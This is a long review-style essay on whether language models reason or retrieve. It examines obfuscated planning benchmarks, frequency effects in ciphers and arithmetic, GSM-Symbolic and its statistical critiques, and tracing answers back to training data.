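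Correct answers alone can't establish whether a language model is reasoning or retrieving. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" When the question was new, a good answer may have shown something about a candidate's reasoning. Now it mostly shows that the candidate has studied collections of interview questions.

Kambhampati applies the same reasoning to fine-tuning. If a model improves after training on planning problems with their solutions, he says, the training has only turned planning into retrieval from a larger memory. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 such problems. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of 600 other problems (20%). They considered this a limited effect, but GPT-3 had solved only 6 of the 600 before fine-tuning. The 600 problems were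 new to the model, so it had learned something that applied beyond its training examples. Kambhampati's argument would classify any improvement from practice, including a person's, as retrieval unless the test problems differ from the practice problems in some specified way.

A system that retrieves plans can't guarantee that they are correct, so something has to check them. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but Kambhampati argues that this helps a model check its own work only if it actually carries out the check. If it retrieves a verdict as it retrieved the plan, the verdict is another guess. In two studies by his group, performance fell when models checked their own answers, because they rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. A human checker who knows the solution and keeps prompting until the model produces it may be doing the planning, like the questioners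 who unconsciously cued the horse Clever Hans to stop tapping.

Kambhampati therefore recommends pairing the model with a separate program that tests each plan and reports its errors. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of such feedback on problems it had failed. It then solved 41 of 50 block-stacking problems and 35 of 50 delivery problems. GPT-4's faulty plans were also approximately right, as one would expect on the retrieval account. A classical planner, which searches for plans by explicit rules, needed an average of 8.9 search steps to repair one of GPT-4's block-stacking plans, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan.

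### One problem in two vocabularies

Kambhampati's test, obfuscation, should lower the performance of a program that retrieves familiar text but not of one that works from the stated rules. Drew McDermott had already used this method in 1998, when he introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition to check that planners did not depend on knowing a particular domain (a type of problem with its own objects and actions).

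The usual domain is Blocksworld, in which one hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can take only a block that is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, provide 600 such problems in plain and obfuscated versions. Here is one of them, with red, blue, orange and yellow renamed a, b, c and d:

| | Plain | Obfuscated |
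|---|---|---|
| Start | Red is on blue | a craves b |
| | Yellow is on orange | d craves c |
| | Blue and orange are on the table | planet b, planet c |
| | Red and yellow are clear | province a, province d |
| | The hand is empty | harmony |
| Goal | Orange is on red | c craves a |
| Step 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | feast d from c |
| Step 2 | Put down yellow | succumb d |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | attack c |
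| Step 4 | Stack orange on red | overcome c from a |

The prompt states the rules for each action, so a solver doesn't have to guess what the words mean. For example, "attack c" requires province c, planet c and harmony. Province c is missing at the start. "Feast d from c" adds it but removes harmony, and "succumb d" then restores harmony, making "attack c" possible. On the plain version, GPT-4 gave a valid plan with two unnecessary steps, taking the red block off the blue one and putting it on the table.

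The obfuscated test is fair to a classical planner, which uses names only as labels, but less clearly fair as a test of reasoning in general, because people also use the meanings of words to keep track of a problem. Valmeekam and colleagues tested 50 people on plain Blocksworld, and 39 produced a valid plan, but there is no matching figure for the obfuscated version. A moderate drop in a model's score could therefore come from reasoning that uses names as an aid, though a drop to almost zero is much harder to reconcile with reasoning from the rules.

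### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

GPT-4's score did drop to almost zero. The table shows its results alongside those of two models from 2024, on problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4's prompt included one worked example, and the other models' prompts included none.

| Model | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
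| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Two further results supported the retrieval account. First, GPT-4 was not reliably better at problems with shorter solutions, which is what one would expect if success depended more on familiarity than on complexity. Second, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the translation from the misleading words back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. A model that could combine translating with planning should have recovered most of its score on ordinary Blocksworld, but GPT-4 reached only 10%.

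The same paper reported the first tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, about a week after its release in September 2024. The model solved 52.8% of the obfuscated problems, far more than the retrieval account had led its supporters to expect. Valmeekam and colleagues still described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner".

The model was still a poor planner by classical standards. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested it on 110 larger problems with plain names, each needing at least 20 steps. It solved 24%. They then made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model correctly called 27 of these impossible, but gave a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for 54. When random strings replaced the plain names, it recognised only 16% of impossible problems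 and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

The researchers used random strings because the misleading vocabulary was public and could have been in o1-preview's training data. But the lower score does not isolate the effect of that possible exposure, because they also switched from English to PDDL, the formal language used by planning programs. Earlier models had done worse with PDDL even when the names were ordinary.

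### Three hundred and sixty new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp later ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks had plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no access to tools. A separate program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced every name.

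For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 of the 360 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, both winners in the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

| Model | Plain | Obfuscated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
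| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 behaved as the retrieval account predicts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, since it solved almost as many tasks as the best classical planner even with every name replaced by a random string. Even models with similar scores on the original tasks differed in how much they relied on names. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about the same number of tasks with the original names, but R1 lost more than three times as many when the names changed. A model's score on the original tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it solved them.

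The tasks were new, but planning researchers have published problems in these domains for decades. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate text shows that it often recognised the domains despite the disguise. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the structure of a grid in which something pushes boxes. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four.

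| Domain | Identified when obfuscated | Plain | Obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 | 31 |
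| Spanner (tightening nuts) | No | 45 | 44 | 30 |

If the model's success on obfuscated tasks had depended on recognising the domain, its score should have fallen far more in the four domains it did not recognise than in the four it did. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised domains (losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1) and from 104 to 97 in the recognised ones. These small differences are imprecise because the model attempted each task only once. For example, it solved four more Transport tasks after obfuscation, although removing the names is unlikely to have made them easier.

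This argument has a gap, because a model might recognise a domain without writing that it has. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, that Google publishes only a summary of the intermediate text the model generates. Recognition could therefore have helped in the other four domains without appearing in the published text. Even so, recognising a domain provides at most a strategy. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and building the goal from there. To carry this out on a new task, a model still has to track where the blocks are over many steps, and no training text contains that information.

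The models needed far more computing resources than a classical planner. A classical planner typically solves one of these tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more intermediate text for obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. For practical planning, these computing requirements may matter more than the difference between 245 and 234. They are less relevant to whether the model retrieves its plans, although the extra text suggests that it had to do more work without familiar names.

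### Shortest plans

A valid plan can be clumsy, so plan length gives further evidence about method. Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems whose shortest solution they could calculate. In most of them, each block needed for the goal was in a different tower. The minimum number of steps is

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(m − 1)

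Here m is the number of blocks in the goal tower, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. It takes two steps to move each of those blocks out of the way and two steps to place each goal block except the lowest. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal was to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks were on top of b3 and three were on top of b16, so the minimum was 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps.

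Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners failed at about 25. They also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract network of points and links, with no mention of blocks, hands or tables. The model still solved large problems, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150.

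The paper describes these plans as tracking the minimum with near-perfect precision, which seems too strong. It also reports that the model solved about 58% of the problems in this series but only 21% with the fewest possible steps, so most of its valid plans must have been longer than necessary. When each tower contained two goal blocks instead of one, the success rate stayed the same, but only 10% of the plans were optimal, and the valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. The comparison with classical planners also favors the model. The planner that guarantees shortest plans had only 60 seconds per problem, and the problems can be solved by a simple method: uncover each goal block in turn and stack it. A general-purpose planner has to search for a solution without being given this method.

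Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of intermediate text for every step of the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this constant ratio as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. But a model that only drafted its answer before giving it would also write more for longer plans, so we can't tell from the ratio alone what the text contributes. The summaries are somewhat better evidence. In the 50-block problem, the model correctly listed all seven blocks above b3, although the prompt gave their positions in scrambled order, and it could not have retrieved that particular list from stored text.

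### Whether the intermediate text is reasoning

Kambhampati now accepts that reasoning models get results but disputes the usual explanation. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he describes what they do as approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this view, intermediate text works like words a person mumbles to jog their memory. It makes a correct answer more likely by changing the context, and it can do so even if it makes no sense.

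Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express this as a condition on the added text A for a task T:

P(model solves T, given T and A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

The condition does not require A to be a valid argument. In reinforcement learning, a program usually checks only the final answer, not the intermediate text. The outside verifier that Kambhampati called for in 2024 is thus now used during training, and the model needs no verifier when it answers. They speculate that models learn to write text that brings a new problem closer to their training distribution.

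Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small, half-billion-parameter models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, the record of a search by the A* algorithm, and the path it found. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the smallest sum of two numbers: the steps taken from the start and the distance left to the goal if there were no walls. A cell five steps from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The search record lists the cells with these numbers, so a program can check every line a trained model writes.

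Models trained on correct search records often wrote invalid ones and still gave a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze, but kept its own correct path. Models trained on these swapped records performed about as well as those trained on correct records, and better on kinds of maze absent from training. When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell, which suggests that a consistent format mattered more than the content. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without reliably making the records more valid.

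The length of a model's record was also a poor guide to effort. Models trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records for an open grid with no walls, which A* solves with almost no work, and many ran out of space. Gemini's ratio of 47 tokens per step may likewise not hold on unfamiliar problems.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe similar results for existing language models. Models fine-tuned on incorrect intermediate steps with correct answers were more accurate on question-answering tasks than models fine-tuned on correct steps. In another of their studies, DeepSeek-R1's long texts were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret.

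These experiments are good evidence that intermediate text can help without being a valid derivation, but they are not evidence that the answers come from retrieval. The maze was new, so there was no stored path to retrieve. A model that writes a search record unrelated to the maze and then gives a correct path found that path some other way, probably in its internal layers. If anything, the result suggests that the model does more computation than appears in its text.

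The content of the text does matter in some tasks. In the experiments on chains of up to nine operations, models generalised when they wrote out the intermediate steps and mostly failed when they did not. Quanta Magazine also reports a 2025 study of large open reasoning models in which 30–60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. The other steps had more effect, so the text contributed to the answers but was not a complete record of the reasoning.

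### The collapse on longer puzzles

The best-known sceptical paper on reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

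Kambhampati attributes the collapse to an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow given its training. On this view, newer models can follow more steps but have probably not learned the algorithm for solving such puzzles.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the tests instead. It argues that some of the puzzles had no solution and that some answers were too long for the models to write out. It adds that a puzzle with a long solution isn't necessarily difficult. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a short rule determines each of them.

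A collapse would also be likely if a model followed the right rule but occasionally slipped. If it got 99.9% of moves right and its errors were independent, it would complete 8 disks (255 moves) 77% of the time, 10 disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. Zero accuracy on long puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. The position of the first error would be more informative, because slips should be spread through the solution, while a horizon should produce errors at about the same depth each time.

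Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied more bluntly in Quanta Magazine, calling the Apple results "wrong" and attributing them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but he offered no new measurements and thought it would be interesting to repeat the tests. Corrêa and colleagues' results partly support him. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one lift-control task. If errors are independent, a model must make fewer than about one error per 2,500 steps to have an even chance of completing a plan that long.

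Bubeck's other claim is weaker. He said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would and that anyone can read its chain of thought for a recent mathematical proof, but OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original chain of thought could read like reasoning without being the process that produced the answer, a possibility Kambhampati's group raises about such text.

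### What the revised account rules out

In 2024, the retrieval account predicted that language models would not do well on obfuscated planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of these tasks, so the prediction failed for this model, although the account may well have been right about GPT-4. The revised account makes no comparably clear prediction. Its supporters can attribute a success to intermediate text that retrieved something useful, and a failure to a problem beyond the model's horizon. Kambhampati and colleagues also claim only that intermediate text need not be meaningful, so it could still be meaningful in any particular case. Quanta Magazine describes the idea as Kambhampati's working hypothesis and reports that he considers it far from settled.

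The horizon could become testable if someone estimated it in advance. For an open model, researchers could measure the longest chains of steps in its training problems and predict where its accuracy will collapse. If the model stayed accurate well beyond that length on a domain invented after its training, the account would be wrong. If accuracy collapsed at the predicted length even with plenty of room to write, the account would gain support.

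Researchers could test whether the intermediate text only cues retrieval by editing it. Suppose a model has written that b34 is on b3, and they change "b34" to "b35". The plan should usually stay the same if the text is only a cue, but it should start moving b35 if the model uses the text as a record of its working. This test requires a model whose full intermediate text researchers can read and alter, which excludes most leading commercial models.

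Impossible problems would be another good test, because a model can't prove that no plan exists by assembling a plausible one. The retrieval account predicts that models will keep producing confident plans for impossible problems in unfamiliar domains, as o1-preview did for 79% of those with random strings. Corrêa and colleagues did not report such a test on the newer models.

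## Sensitivity to frequency and to altered versions of familiar tasks

Kambhampati's obfuscated planning problems test one case of a prediction that the deflationary accounts share. If a model's answers come from stored or averaged examples, it should be more accurate on common inputs, tasks and answers, where it has more examples to draw on. It should also do worse when someone slightly changes a familiar task, even if the new version is no harder. Models up to 2024 mostly behaved this way. Some of the effects have since almost disappeared, and others could equally come from a system that reasons.

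### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three models trained on the Pile, so they could count how often each number occurred in the training text. They asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a few solved examples in the prompt. The first number was below 100 and the second was at most 50. They then computed a performance gap:

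Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of first numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

Given two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher with the most common numbers than with the rarest. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

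The gap probably overstates the effect of frequency, because the most common numbers in ordinary text are mostly small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. GPT-J's accuracy on the neighbouring numbers 24 and 23 differed by more than 20 points, which is more convincing evidence of an effect. But the gap nearly vanished when the task was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, so frequency may matter less once a model has a rule it can apply reliably.

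### Decoding a shift cipher

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that next-word training would make models sensitive to probability even in tasks where it should be irrelevant. The paper claimed that improbable tasks and answers are harder for models, not that they are impossible.

One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and one decodes it by counting back 13 places from each letter. With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx", and the procedure is the same except that one counts back 12 places. However, a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers.

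GPT-4 perfectly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. When the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." On 100 ordinary sentences, its accuracy was 82% for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used), about 50% for a shift of 13, and below 3% for all the others. It scored 2% for a shift of 2, which can hardly be more difficult than both 1 and 3.

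Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

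The last row is a useful check because ascending and descending order appear about equally often on web pages. GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues replaced words in ordinary sentences with unlikely ones and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the altered ones.

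### The same tests on a reasoning model

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview and found that the difference in scores between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. On acronyms, for example, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

Scores this close to the maximum could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was again clearly better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at decoding with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the decoded sentence was unlikely. On some rare tasks, it was as accurate as on the common versions but wrote far more intermediate text.

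o1-preview was much better than GPT-4 overall, but the answer's probability affected its accuracy at least as much. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, a difference of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

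### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one assumption behind each of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess, and asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10.

A model that fails at base-9 addition could be failing in different ways. Base 9 has no digit 9, so one carries at nine instead of ten. In 45 + 36, 5 + 6 is eleven, or one nine and two left over, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 82. A model that added in base 10 would answer 81, while one that worked in base 9 but omitted the carry would answer 72.

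Wu and colleagues partly checked whether models understood the changed conditions by also asking for the next number after a given one. In base 9, for example, the number after 28 is 30. GPT-4 usually passed such checks, so it had understood the conditions, but it still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the original ones. In arithmetic, some models fell from near-perfect accuracy to near zero. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt reduced the gap for GPT-4 but did not eliminate it.

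All the models that Wu and colleagues tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this, because base 16 has 256 pairs of single digits to add and base 11 has only 121, which should make base 16 harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that no objective measure of difficulty may exist.

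Two other results count against pure recitation. On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the changed conditions, and models that were better at the familiar version of a task were usually better at the changed version too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers got longer, and took this as a sign of memorisation. For four-digit sums, a well-practised procedure seems a better explanation, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and the training text is unlikely to contain the sums of more than a small share of them.

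### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways, keeping the solution steps the same. In further versions they added clauses that made the problem longer, or a detail irrelevant to the answer. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

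| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Their paper became one of the most cited pieces of evidence for a deflationary view, but the second column of figures supports that view only weakly.

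The main problem is that the original score is based on only 100 questions. At 88%, its standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3 points, so chance alone could easily shift it by 6 points, about the size of Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Taken together, the results for all 25 models are weak evidence of a real decline.

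Two of those four exceptions may be mistakes in the published results. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version scored 61% and 74% on the original problems, yet the paper reports the same average, 74.6%, and the same spread for both on the new ones. The same is true of Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse. Such coincidences are very unlikely, so somebody may have copied the figures from one row to another.

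Mirzadeh and colleagues also drew attention to how much scores varied between the 50 sets of questions. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets were just over 12 points apart. But chance alone could explain this variation. If each answer independently had a 79% chance of being right, the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

The new questions also contained larger numbers. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys and the new versions had between 100 and 500. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated that this change alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%, which is most of the drop observed across the benchmark.

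Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, none above 30 billion parameters, with a method that allowed for some problems being harder than others. The difference was significant for eight models, but for four of those it stopped being significant after the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers. One of the eight, Phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns, though the drop in these two models was significant only with the original prompt.

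In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so it is wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. Their argument is reasonable when only the names change, because new names cannot make the arithmetic harder, and Gemma2-9b's answers still varied. That variation shows that the model was unreliable in a way that depended on surface details, but not that it had no method for solving the problems. They also did not measure how consistent schoolchildren are.

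### Irrelevant details

The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

A pupil might do the same, assuming that a detail in a mathematics problem is there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because Apple had not released its questions, Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant details for 945 problems. The models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the details and kept only the 117 that no reasonable reader would use in the calculation. It removed, for example, a statement that the same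 bags "used to contain 8 kgs" the season before. On the remaining problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because this same version had lost about 32 points in 2024. Improvements in the model can't explain why its drop nearly disappeared, so the difference must lie in the questions. However, the filter may have kept mainly the details that are easiest to ignore. A second model used as a checker often disagreed about which details to keep, although the drop was negligible with its selection too. With only 117 problems, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points.

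Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every error in the original study. One problem gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and clearly asked what Liam should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Other tests from 2026 also found small effects in strong models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Distracting context made GPT-4o-mini's performance collapse, but not that of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were also robust to most changes of format and wording. *TEMPER* (2026) reworded problems in emotional language. Thirteen of 14 open models did significantly worse on GSM8K, while the scores of GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 fell by 1–3%, which was not significant. But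 all four started above 94%, so a loss of two points could mean a third more errors.

### Why a reasoner would also be sensitive to frequency

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second how common the answer is in general. One of their coded sentences contained the invented name "Annathon", which GPT-4 decoded as "Annabeth". If its reading of the letters favoured "Annathon" by 10 to 1, but "Annabeth" were 1,000 times as common, the odds would be 100 to 1 for "Annabeth". A decoder that is unsure of the letters will be right more often if it considers how common the name is, as people do when they read bad handwriting, while one that is certain of every letter would ignore this.

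An effect of the answer's frequency is therefore evidence that the model was uncertain, but doesn't distinguish decoding from retrieval. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's preferences separately from its decoding, by presenting random letters as a cipher and asking for the shift. Every shift is equally plausible, so any that the model favours must reflect its prior expectations.

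Frequency can also affect a reasoner's performance through practice. Most adults add quickly and accurately in base 10, but would be slow and make mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse on their changed tasks under time pressure but could manage them with enough time, though they did not test this. Similarly, o1-preview wrote more text when working on rare ciphers. Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 some room to work by asking it to think step by step, but it still did much worse on the unfamiliar versions.

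If a model that retrieves answers and a model that reasons would both probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, a drop in performance is little evidence for one account over the other. The size of the drop is more informative.

### Drops and collapses

A model's accuracy drops if it gets worse but still solves many of the altered problems. It collapses if the model does no better than it would without any method for the task. The accounts differ in which of these they predict:

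| Account | Prediction for an altered task |
|---|---|
| Stored answers or n-gram counts | Collapse, often with the answer to the familiar version |
| Approximate retrieval | Collapse, unless similar altered versions are also in the training text |
| Interpolation, kernel regression or nearest neighbours | A drop that grows with distance from the training examples, and eventually a collapse |
| A general method, applied imperfectly | A drop that shrinks when the model has more room to work |

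GPT-4's results on rare ciphers and obfuscated planning problems look like a collapse. The results of o1-preview on the ciphers and Gemini 3.1 Pro on planning fit the last row better. The third row is the hardest to test, because a defender can choose a measure of distance that fits any drop in performance.

As with the Tower of Hanoi, small errors can make a partial loss of accuracy look like a total one, because a decoded sentence counts as correct only if every letter is right. A model that got 90% of letters right would decode only about 1.5% of 40-letter sentences correctly. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "Well, if they don't come, so be it" into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it", so it had clearly decoded part of the message. With a shift of 8, it produced a fluent sentence almost unrelated to the original. Both answers score zero, although only the second suggests that the model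 had no method for decoding.

A small drop can likewise conceal a good deal of retrieval. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share r of the familiar problems, perhaps because it trained on near-duplicates of them, and works out the rest with accuracy c. It then scores r + (1 − r)c on the familiar problems and c on the altered ones, so

r = (familiar − altered) / (1 − altered)

For Gemma2-9b-it, which scored 87.0% on GSM-Symbolic's original problems and 79.1% on the new ones, r is 38%. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the new problems were no harder and that none of the difference was due to chance. For GPT-4o, r is 2%. For o1-preview it is 45%, but that figure comes from a difference of about three questions in 100, which could easily be chance. When a model solves nearly all the problems in both versions, we can't tell from its accuracy how many of the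 answers it had stored.

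## Tracing answers back to training documents

When developers publish a model's training data or study their own, researchers can look for the documents behind a particular answer. They can search the data for the same words, or estimate how the answer would change if one document were added or removed before training.

### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds pieces of a model's answer in its training text. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool searches these documents with infini-gram's index and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

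It first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are long or contain rare words. It keeps one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping stretches, and ranks the documents by the words they share with the prompt and the answer.

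In one example, OLMo solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The tool found one line of OLMo's calculation, showing that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the data used after pretraining. But OLMo would write the same line whether it had stored it or worked it out. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer.

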